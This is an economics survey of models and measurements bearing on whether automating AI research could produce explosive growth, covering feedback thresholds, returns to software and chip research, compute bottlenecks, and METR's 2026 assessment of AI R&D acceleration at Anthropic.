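The strength of the feedback is a single number, Φ, which is the further increase in output that eventually follows from a 1% increase. If output rises by 1%, research spending does too, and ideas rise by a third of 1%. These ideas raise output through both people and machines. After firms have automated more tasks and invested in more machines, the machines' part counts in proportion to the ratio of capital's income to labour's, about 0.57. So for the private business version,

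Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) = 0.95

and for the computer version Φ is 2.06. Growth settles at a constant rate when Φ is below 1 and explodes when it is above 1. Aghion and colleagues found the same kind of threshold, but theirs required σ to be 1.

At 0.95 the economy is just below the threshold. With population growing by 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow by 19% a year (1% × 0.95/0.05), but it would take far longer than a century to reach that rate.

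Nobody knows how hard the last tasks will be to automate, so Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions. In one, people always do 3% of tasks, and growth eventually drops to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In another, machines can do every task after a finite time, and growth explodes regardless of Φ. In their baseline, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and the outcome depends on Φ. If machines improve only at their historical rate, the three cases look the same for about 75 years, which illustrates Korinek and Suh's warning that we can learn little about the last tasks from past growth.

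The numbers in the March draft were provisional, and Charles Jones presented newer ones in May. If automation continues as in the past, growth rises from 2.0% a year in 2020 to 2.3% in 2040, 2.6% in 2060 and 3.0% in 2080. Income per person is 4% above its old trend in 2040, 15% above in 2060 and 38% above in 2080. If machines everywhere improve like computers, growth is 4.7% at the start, 7.3% in 2030 and 13.0% in 2040. Income per person is then 3.2 times its old trend in 2040 and 23.5 times in 2050.

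The faster path starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7%, but nothing like that happened in the following years. Its dates make sense only as years counted from a break with the past that has not yet appeared in the growth data. If the break came in 2027, for example, growth would reach 13% in 2047.

The slow path also depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation for Φ, which for the private business sector is

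Φ ≈ [0.5 + 1.7/(1 − σ)] / 3

Here 1.7 is the automation rate in per cent and 3 is the growth rate of total output. At σ = 0.3, Φ is close to 1. At 0.4 and 0.5, the range of Young's estimates, Φ is 1.1 and 1.3, and growth would explode. But with Φ = 1.3 and growth of 2% today, the explosion would be more than 160 years away, according to the formula from the first section, T = 1/(ε · g₀) with ε = Φ − 1. A higher σ would change the eventual outcome without making the next few decades very different. A faster automation rate raises Φ much more. At 4% a year, roughly the rate in the computer industry, Φ is about 2 even with σ at 0.3.

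Weak links delay gains but do not protect an economy against harm. Charles Jones warns in his essay that breaking only one link is enough to do damage, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system.

### Objections to projecting from the past

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) responded to the January draft, in which output was only 4% above trend by 2040. He accepted the historical accounting but thought it would change few optimists' minds, because a growth economist could have written the same model ten years earlier.

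One of his objections is that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in fixed proportions. Inventors should instead concentrate on a task that holds back the whole economy, because automating it would be very profitable. This is a strong point. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort moves to where automation is possible, but they don't model it. Their historical automation rates already reflect inventors' past efforts to remove weak links, so the objection matters most if AI makes such efforts more successful than they used to be.

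Coey also doubted that the equation for new ideas would stay the same. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would lower β, and choose their experiments better, which would raise λ. Either change would increase r, and Φ would rise in proportion. A rise in r from a third to 0.36 would push the private business version over the threshold.

Coey also suggests separating ideas about AI from all other ideas, adding digital workers that an economy can build, and letting machines help people with a task instead of only replacing them. Digital workers may add less than he expects, because machines in the model can already replace people completely in any task where they are cheaper, and the economy can already build more of them. Digital workers would instead change the speed of automation. Machines that help people would matter more. Jones and Tonetti assume that a computer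 makes nobody better at the tasks that remain human, and ask whether a graduate today, without a computer, could write a better essay than a graduate in 1950. But a doctor who uses AI to check a diagnosis is still doing a human task, only faster. Coey conceded that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

The sharpest disagreement is over how long people will keep the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti think that for several decades people may still be comforting dementia patients at night, rewiring old buildings and running kindergartens. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (July 2026) predicts that by about 2030 machines will do better than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. It also predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest simulation.

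The post argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to carry over what they learned from one task to another, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 are too old to show the effect. It also argues that σ, which is 0.2 in the draft it discusses, stops mattering once people no longer limit growth. This is true in the model, where growth explodes for any σ if machines do everything. In a real economy, σ would still matter between different kinds of machine work. If robots and chips were plentiful but power stations took years to build, electricity would limit growth, and the post itself predicts that energy will do so after 2030.

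Jones and Tonetti partly answer the complaint about old data with their computer version, which assumes a clear break with the past. They regard their two versions as extremes and expect the truth to be a mixture. Charles Jones also cites self-driving cars, which were still spreading slowly more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a race for them in 2005. He also cites radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

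But neither version covers what Bayesian Investor expects. By ChatGPT's estimates, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. To reduce that to 5% by 2030, machines would have to take over about 19% of the remaining tasks every year, more than ten times the historical rate and over four times the rate in the computer industry. Bayesian Investor bases the case for such a jump on robots, claiming that the rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks will carry over to physical work, that robots' software can already learn about as well as people, and that ordinary engineering will solve the remaining hardware problems. The post cites two robot-control systems as evidence of dexterity, ALOHA Unleashed and a model that combines vision, language and action. These systems show that robots can learn delicate movements, but not that factories could soon build enough robots, cheaply enough, to do most of the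 world's physical work.

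## Feedback between software, chips and general research, 2026

Coey wanted a growth model that separates ideas about AI from all other ideas and includes digital workers that an economy can build. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) provides one. It divides research into three kinds: software research, which makes AI programs more efficient; chip research; and general research, which raises productivity in the rest of the economy.

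Separating software, chips and general research matters because the difficulty of finding new ideas rises much faster in some fields than in others, and because progress in one field speeds up progress in another. For example, OpenAI trains its models on Nvidia's chips, and Google has used an AI system called AlphaChip to help design its own chips.

### Two technologies that help each other

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling S doubles the AI work that a given set of chips can do. Suppose AI does all the software research on a fixed number of chips. Research effort is then proportional to S, and the idea production function with λ = 1 gives

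growth rate of S = ν · S / S^β

Growth accelerates if β is below 1, which is again the condition that returns to research, r, are above 1.

Now let H be the amount of computing that a dollar's worth of chips provides, and suppose that each technology makes the other easier to improve:

growth rate of S = ν_S · H^a / S^(β_S)

growth rate of H = ν_H · S^b / H^(β_H)

The exponents a and b measure the spillovers between the two fields, and β_S and β_H measure diminishing returns within each. If S grows at the rate g_S and H at g_H, software progress speeds up when a·g_H is larger than β_S·g_S. Chip progress speeds up when b·g_S is larger than β_H·g_H. Both can happen at once only if

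a · b > β_S · β_H

Growth can accelerate only if the product of the two spillovers exceeds the product of the two diminishing-returns parameters. Take β_S = 1 and β_H = 0.2, and let both spillovers be 0.5. The products are 0.25 and 0.2, so growth can accelerate. If software is improving by 10% a year and chips by 22%, the growth rate of software rises by 1% a year (0.5 × 22 − 10), from 10% to 10.1%, and the growth rate of chips rises by 0.6%. Without the spillovers, both growth rates would fall. With spillovers of 0.4, their product is only 0.16, and progress in both fields fades.

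When there are more than two fields, Davidson and colleagues use a matrix to list how strongly each field helps each of the others. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the loops, determines whether growth explodes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw the same kind of model as a network of arrows. A loop's strength is the product of its arrows' strengths, so one weak arrow makes the whole loop weak.

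Automation creates spillovers of this kind. If AI does a fraction f_S of software research, better chips run more AI researchers and a equals f_S. More efficient software runs more of them too, which lowers the net diminishing returns in software from β_S to β_S − f_S. Chip research changes in the same way, so the condition becomes

f_S · f_H > (β_S − f_S) · (β_H − f_H)

Multiplying out the right-hand side and dividing by β_S·β_H gives f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1. Since r = 1/β when λ = 1, this becomes f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H > 1.

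### Output that pays for more machines

The analysis so far assumes a fixed number of chips, but an economy can also buy more. AI labour then equals software efficiency times computing per dollar times the value of the chips in use. Tracing the effects of a 1% rise in AI labour shows how these factors fit together.

Software research effort rises by f_S per cent, and software eventually improves by f_S·r_S per cent. Chips improve by f_H·r_H per cent, and general technology by f_A·r_A per cent. Better general technology leads to more ordinary capital, and together they raise output by f_A·r_A/(1 − α) per cent, where 1 − α is labour's share of income. AI also does a fraction f_Y of the work that people used to do in production, which adds f_Y per cent to output once capital has caught up.

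If the economy always spends the same share of output on chips, the rise in output buys that many per cent more of them. Adding up the three parts of AI labour, the first 1% leads to a further increase of

f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1 − α) per cent

Growth explodes if this sum is above 1. Without the two middle terms, it is the condition from Aghion and colleagues' chapter.

That chapter's faulty proof had bothered Charles Jones for years. He gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, obtained a much simpler proof, and published it in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026). Davidson and colleagues use the proof's method. In the proof, the strength of the feedback is a "loop gain", the effect of ideas on capital multiplied by the effect of capital on ideas. The proof also shows why wear on machines does not affect the threshold. Wear removes a constant percentage of the capital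 each year, while the feedback adds a percentage that keeps rising.

### Thirteen per cent

Davidson and colleagues set r_S at about 1, r_H at 5 and r_A at 0.32, with labour's share at 0.6. The values of r_H and r_A come from measurements by Bloom and colleagues, whose β of 0.2 for chips gives an r_H of 1/0.2. The table shows what each term contributes in six cases. Any dates in the last column come from Davidson and colleagues' simulations.

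| Tasks automated | Software | Chips | General research | Production | Sum | Output becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% everywhere | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1.00 | – |
| 20% of chip research only | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | – |
| All software research only | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | – |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.33 | about 6 years |
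| 15% everywhere | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.13 | about 16 years |
| 20% everywhere | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.51 | about 9 years |

(The paper's running text swaps the last two dates, but the note to its figure has them in this order.)

The first three cases are exactly on the border of explosive growth. Growth becomes explosive if an economy automates a little more than 13% of tasks in every sector, or slightly more than a fifth of chip research and nothing else. If all research were of one kind, with r at 0.32, the threshold for equal automation in every sector would be 65%. Nearly all of the difference comes from chips, which account for two thirds of the sum in the first row.

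By these figures, automating a task in chip research counts five times as much as automating one in production and about nine times as much as automating one in general research. A later column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, says it counts about ten times as much as automating a task in production. The formula does not give that ratio, and the authors may have meant the comparison with general research.

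Growth from software research alone is more sensitive to the value of r_S. If the stock of chips were fixed and AI did all of the research, software would improve at a constant exponential rate with r_S at exactly 1. That rate would rise over time if r_S were 1.2 and fall if it were 0.8.

Even below the threshold, automation can speed up growth a great deal. If each round of feedback is a fraction x of the one before, the rounds add up to 1/(1 − x) times the first effect. The total is twice the first effect when x is 0.5 and ten times when x is 0.9. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of all tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate.

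### How the simulations get to six years

The six-year case has a smaller sum than the case with 20% automation everywhere, but its singularity comes three years earlier, probably because software already improves so fast. According to the authors' column, the computing needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, so efficiency has tripled every year. The improvement under Moore's law is around 40% a year. When AI does all the software research, human labour no longer limits the fastest-improving technology, and even modest improvements in chips are enough to push growth past the threshold for a singularity.

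Davidson and colleagues accept that a singularity could take many decades in an economy just above the border. But their own estimated dates for it are early because software and chips already improve much faster than the economy grows.

The dates also depend on several assumptions that the authors acknowledge as weaknesses.

The value of r_S comes from research on chess engines and computer vision, because there was little direct evidence about large language models. The six-year result holds only if this value is nearly right. If r_S were 0.5, automating all software research and 5% of everything else would give a sum of only 0.83, and there would be no explosion. The 13% threshold would rise only to 14%.

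The simulated economy also spends a fixed share of its output on chips and on each kind of research, regardless of the returns. AI has not developed this way so far. The world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, which means it has more than tripled every year. If chips improved by 40% a year, spending on them must have more than doubled annually. A fixed share omits this surge in spending, but also its end, which must come before chips absorb all of output.

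The third assumption, that the economy starts on a balanced growth path, makes this problem worse. If recent software progress has depended on a temporary boom in computing and hiring, it will slow when the boom ends, and the simulation's starting rate is too high. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress in algorithms has historically depended on ever more computing, and that shortages of power or capital may limit the growth of computing.

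### Whether chips really have returns of five

The 13% figure depends most on the value of r_H. Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the paper, explained the value in *Basil Halperin*, a podcast interview with Benzell and Fradkin. r_H is the yearly improvement in chips, about 40%, divided by the yearly growth in the number of chip researchers, about 8%.

Fradkin objected that those researchers did not produce the 40% alone. People who wrote design software also contributed, as did mobile phone makers, whose demand let factories produce on a larger scale. The paper was about spillovers between fields but relied on an estimate that ignored them. Halperin agreed completely. He said that a new estimate that included spillovers would show stronger diminishing returns and make a singularity less likely, and that this should be his and his co-authors' next paper.

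If half of the improvement in chips came from outside the field, r_H would be 2.5 and the threshold for equal automation would rise from 13% to 20%. Some of the lost feedback would return if AI also automated that outside work, but general research has much lower returns than chips do. Another problem with the estimate is that Bloom and colleagues measured transistors per chip, whereas the model requires computing per dollar, and the two have not always moved together.

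Seth Benzell asked how anyone could use today's values to describe an economy in the middle of an explosion. Halperin said he had no reason to think they would stay the same while the economy grew by ten orders of magnitude. He called models like his mathematical "fables", useful for checking whether reasoning is consistent but not for quantitative forecasts. He did trust the ranking, in which diminishing returns are strongest in the economy as a whole, weaker in software and weakest in chips. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. It supports the conclusion that automating chip research matters far more than its small share of the economy suggests, but not any particular date for an explosion.

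Halperin's own forecast was more cautious than the simulations. He gave a 10% to 15% chance of things becoming "really crazy" before 2030.

### Feedback takes time

The equations also assume that every improvement feeds back at once. In reality, feedback comes in rounds, because someone has to train the next model or manufacture the next chip before it can help to design the one after. Ord (2026) examined the effect of this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and calls the length of a round the generation time.

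Suppose a technology starts at 1 and improves at a yearly rate equal to its own square. If it improves continuously, it becomes infinite after one year. If it improves once a year, each value is the previous one plus its square, giving 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the value never becomes infinite because only finitely many rounds occur before any given date. Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

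An early example, by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985, meets this condition. He imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. The same researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But a chip factory cannot produce a new generation of chips in an afternoon, and Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get anywhere near zero. He therefore expects strong feedback to produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity.

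This mainly affects the date of the explosion. If a generation of chips takes two years to design and produce, only three rounds of chip improvement fit into the six years of the simulation, while software rounds can be much shorter. The explosion would still not be small or harmless, since a 3.3-million-fold improvement in five years would be hard to tell from a singularity while it was happening.

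The loop through the whole economy is probably the slowest, because higher output must first pay for new chips. Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on the loop inside AI research partly for this reason. Their rough calculation suggests that this loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They note, however, that the economic loop can operate long before AI has any visible effect on GDP, because an AI company that earns more from better models can spend the money on chips.

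Ord's other reservation is that these models may instead underestimate AI's effect. In them, AI labour grows because the same computers run more copies of a system as good as a human researcher, but the systems never become more intelligent. He calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

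### How fast automation must go to outrun bottlenecks

Every figure so far assumes that σ between tasks is 1, which Davidson and colleagues do not believe. They describe bottlenecks as an important feature of the economics of AI, and Halperin put the chance that bottlenecks will not matter at 5% to 10%.

With σ below 1, the fractions f in the explosion condition need a new meaning. What counts is AI's weight, the percentage by which total labour or research effort rises when AI labour rises by 1%. At σ = 1 the weight equals the fraction of tasks that AI does. In the task model from the earlier sections, with M units of AI labour and L of human labour, the general formula is

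AI's weight / people's weight = [f/(1 − f)]^(1/σ) / (M/L)^((1−σ)/σ)

The weight of AI labour falls as its supply grows, because AI's tasks are already well supplied and the human tasks are the bottleneck. Automating more tasks raises the weight again. The two effects cancel when f/(1 − f) grows in proportion to (M/L)^(1−σ). To keep the weight from falling, the ratio of human-only tasks to automated tasks must therefore shrink at least (1 − σ) times as fast as AI labour grows relative to human labour.

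Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI does 20% of tasks in every sector, with one unit of AI labour for every four of human labour. AI's weight is then also 20%, and the sum in the explosion condition is 1.51. The table shows how the economy changes as AI labour grows.

| AI labour per unit of human labour | AI's weight if it still does 20% of tasks | Tasks AI must do to keep its weight at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 20% |
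| 2.5 | 2.4% | 44% |
| 25 | 0.25% | 71% |
| 2,500 | 0.0025% | 96% |

Without further automation, the explosion would end almost as soon as it started, because AI labour would have to grow only 1.6-fold for its weight to fall below the 13% threshold. With fast enough automation, the weight never falls and the explosion continues as if σ were 1. This is the meaning of the paper's claim that bottlenecks do not overturn its result.

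This requirement is demanding. If AI labour grew by 40% a year relative to human labour and σ were 0.5, the ratio of human-only to automated tasks would have to shrink by about 15% a year (1.4^−0.5 ≈ 0.85). With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, it would have to shrink by about 21%. That ratio fell by about 3% a year in the American private business sector between 1950 and 2023, according to ChatGPT's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti used. In an explosion, AI labour grows at an ever faster rate, so automation would have to keep speeding up as well. AI that learned new kinds of work quickly might make automation this fast, but the paper establishes only how fast it has to be, and the authors' column describes the result as "a statement about possibility".

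The requirement cannot be met if some tasks always need a person. If 3% of tasks in every sector do, the ratio of human-only to automated tasks can never fall below 3/97. In the example, AI reaches that limit when its labour has grown about 17,000-fold. AI's weight can only decline from then on, and after another tenfold increase in its labour, that weight is 2.4%, far too low to keep the feedback going. Total effective labour in each sector still grows enormously before levelling off at about 1,100 times what people could supply on their own.

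But software and chips could still improve at a runaway pace if people kept only some of the work in production. If AI could do every task in software and chip research, those two technologies would have a combined strength of 6 without any help from the rest of the economy. Whether ordinary output followed would depend on how much AI could do in general research and production. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that the economy needs, and show that narrow abilities can accelerate without broad ones. This acceleration could also be brief, because some algorithms have little room left to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become only twice as efficient.

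## Measurements inside AI research, 2024 to 2026

AI research is the first field in which machines supply much of the labour that produces new ideas, so it tests these models most directly. The simulations in the last section set the returns to software research, r, at about 1, the threshold between progress that keeps speeding up on a fixed number of chips and progress that fades. Since 2024, researchers have tried to find out whether r is actually above or below 1.

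### Returns to software research

Estimating r requires measuring both software efficiency and research effort. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) took their best data from Stockfish, a free chess program. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent reductions in computing, and measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day.

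Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an r of 2.4. This shortcut, which also produced the returns of 5 for chips, works only if efficiency is already growing at its long-run rate. Erdil and his co-authors also fitted the whole idea production function to 255 measurements of efficiency and estimated r at 0.83. At that value, 23% growth in testing can sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency. Part of the growth above that rate came from a single jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network.

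For other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress and the number of people who had published on the subject. Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the same method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, using the number of papers. The table gives the results. The last two rows are Ho and Whitfill's, as quoted by Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The ranges are 90% intervals, except for chess, which has a 95% interval.

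| Software | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded from evidence of this kind that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

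Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from other fields. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, commonly uses residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect the true returns are higher than their estimates. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research in AI companies, so including it would mean that less growth in effort had produced the same progress.

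Erdil and colleagues also tested whether their data showed any effect of research effort. The chess data did (p = 0.004), but the American productivity data from Bloom and colleagues did not (p = 0.13). Research and productivity had both grown so smoothly that the 67 yearly figures contained about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent ones would. They estimated r for the American economy at 0.25, not far from the usual 0.32, but both figures depend on the reasonable assumption that more research raises productivity, which these data do little to support.

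### Whether computing can replace researchers

Because AI companies also use large amounts of computing for experiments, Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate of r from OpenAI's records since late 2022. OpenAI's spending on computing grew 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. They put computing at two thirds of research spending, so total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, which gives an r just below 1.

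If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing and researchers is 1, AI researchers can expand only the third of research effort that comes from labour. With a fixed number of chips, the returns that drive the feedback are then a third of r. For language models, this lowers the returns from 1.89 to 0.63, so the feedback fades.

If σ is above 1, researchers can eventually make up for a lack of computing, so r above 1 is enough for progress to keep accelerating. With σ below 1, fixed computing stops the acceleration unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their budgets between researchers and computing from 2014 to 2024. The companies spent a growing share of their money on computing even as it became much cheaper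 relative to researchers' pay. Buyers do this when one input can replace another, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

But researchers may need experiments on the scale of the leading models, and those models have grown faster than computing has become cheaper. If computing halves in price while a model needs ten times as much of it, each experiment costs five times as much. On this measure, the companies spent a growing share on experiments as experiments became more expensive, as people do with things they cannot replace. The same 27 yearly observations gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, so the estimate is effectively zero, which means extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

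The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio taken from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI that year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development computing and final training runs used 10%. A different ratio would not affect the results if it had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

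Values of σ between these extremes also matter. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson noted that, under one formula, a σ of 0.83 limits the speed-up from unlimited superintelligent researchers to about 30-fold. Jones and Tonetti's formula for free tasks gives a similar limit of 2^5, or 32, if labour and computing have equal weight. With σ at 0.5, the limit would be only twofold.

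### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues asked how much research productivity rises when AI becomes more capable. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

They set r at 1 because research effort and software efficiency had both been roughly tripling each year. Comparisons between models trained with different amounts of computing imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. For AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, those 4.5 points must at least double research productivity, so that efficiency can double again just as easily. Research productivity must therefore rise by at least about 15% per point, compounded continuously.

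Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold rise.

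Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the effect. The engineers' productivity is also only one part of research. If labour accounted for a third of research effort and σ were 1, a fourfold gain in their productivity would raise total effort by only 60%, or about 3% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. One cited estimate is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting all stages of development. With research effort still tripling, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the observed 9%. The benefit per point also seems to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could therefore hide an acceleration that has already begun.

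AI companies could supply much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much these companies spend on running AI systems for research, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An easy first step would be to ask research managers how much faster their work would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

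### Wider and cheaper AI labour

The basic idea production function implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, considered this implausible and divided research into tasks, as Aghion and colleagues had done. AI can then improve by doing more of the tasks or by becoming cheaper to run on those it already does. If the numbers of people and chips are fixed, lasting acceleration is possible only if both happen fast enough.

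If AI becomes cheaper but doesn't learn new tasks, the tasks left to people limit progress. If it learns more tasks without becoming cheaper, the same chips have to cover more work. For example, if there are 1,000 researchers and the chips can do the work of 1,000 more, total research effort can never exceed that of 2,000 researchers, however many tasks AI can do.

Tadepalli turned each requirement into a ratio that must be above 1. For cheaper AI labour, the ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. With continuous compounding, these rates are 92% and 86% a year, which gives a ratio of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52).

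To measure wider capability, Tadepalli used the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and better software accounts for an estimated 46% of that growth. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculated that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the remaining hours of research work. Better software alone would then remove about 69% of the remaining human work every year. Using a σ of 0.61 gives a ratio of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

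This second ratio looks much too optimistic. It uses a rate of 69% a year, whereas ChatGPT's estimates for the computer industry give roughly 4% of remaining tasks. Tadepalli assumed that a model can do every research task up to its time horizon, but METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and need little outside context. The calculation also depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour would cut the ratio from 3.45 to about 1.4.

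Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges to see how the uncertainties combine. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the sets. In 37%, only the capability ratio was above 1, because AI labour did not become cheaper fast enough. In 7%, only the ratio for the cost of AI labour was above 1, and in the remaining 7% neither was. Tadepalli warned against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

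The most valuable missing measurement is how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. In the simulations, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. Progress accelerated in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of rates and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

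Existing measurements of yearly efficiency gains differ by more than a factor of ten. Adjusted for better chips, the computing cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of 3.2 a year among openly available models. Another study attributed most of the gains in training efficiency to methods that work much better at large scale, and found that gains that did not depend on scale were only 9% a year. The ratio for cheaper labour would be about 1.4 with the first figure and about 0.1 with the second.

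Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing used for experiments. If research effort included it, as in Ho and Whitfill's second estimate, effort would have grown by 115% a year instead of 86%, and the ratio for cheaper labour would fall from 1.07 to 0.8, below the requirement.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these estimates rely on public data. For 11 weeks from mid-August 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal records, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

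METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

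Software may have accelerated more than the scores did. If software and computing had each previously supplied about half of the improvement, and computing's contribution continued at the same speed, software would have to improve 2.8 times as fast for the total to improve 1.9 times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration with people and computing held fixed, so this does not yet meet their definition. But a lasting speed-up would mean more than a one-time boost from better tools, because the effect of such a boost fades, as it did after the tenfold jump in researchers in the earlier example. With λ and β at 1 and research effort tripling every year, software would be improving only 1.3 times as fast as before one year after a threefold boost. For progress to stay at least twice as fast as before, AI would have to keep adding to research effort.

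In informal polls in October, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers little weight, because people had answered quickly and faster individuals do not speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. Even if the staff were right, progress need not have become 12 times as fast, because with σ at 1 and labour a third of research effort, that effort would rise only 2.3-fold.

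The assessment's main weakness is that outsiders cannot check most of the important evidence. Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

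METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Infobae notes that METR's understanding changed several times during the review. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot use the assessment to decide between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

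The figure of 1.9 could also be too high, because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. This is still the strongest evidence so far that machine labour has sped up the production of ideas, because it comes from the models' results and not only from what staff say about their own productivity.

### Choosing experiments and judging ideas

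If AI can write code and run experiments, people may still be needed to decide which experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic has compared its models with human researchers on AI research decisions. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

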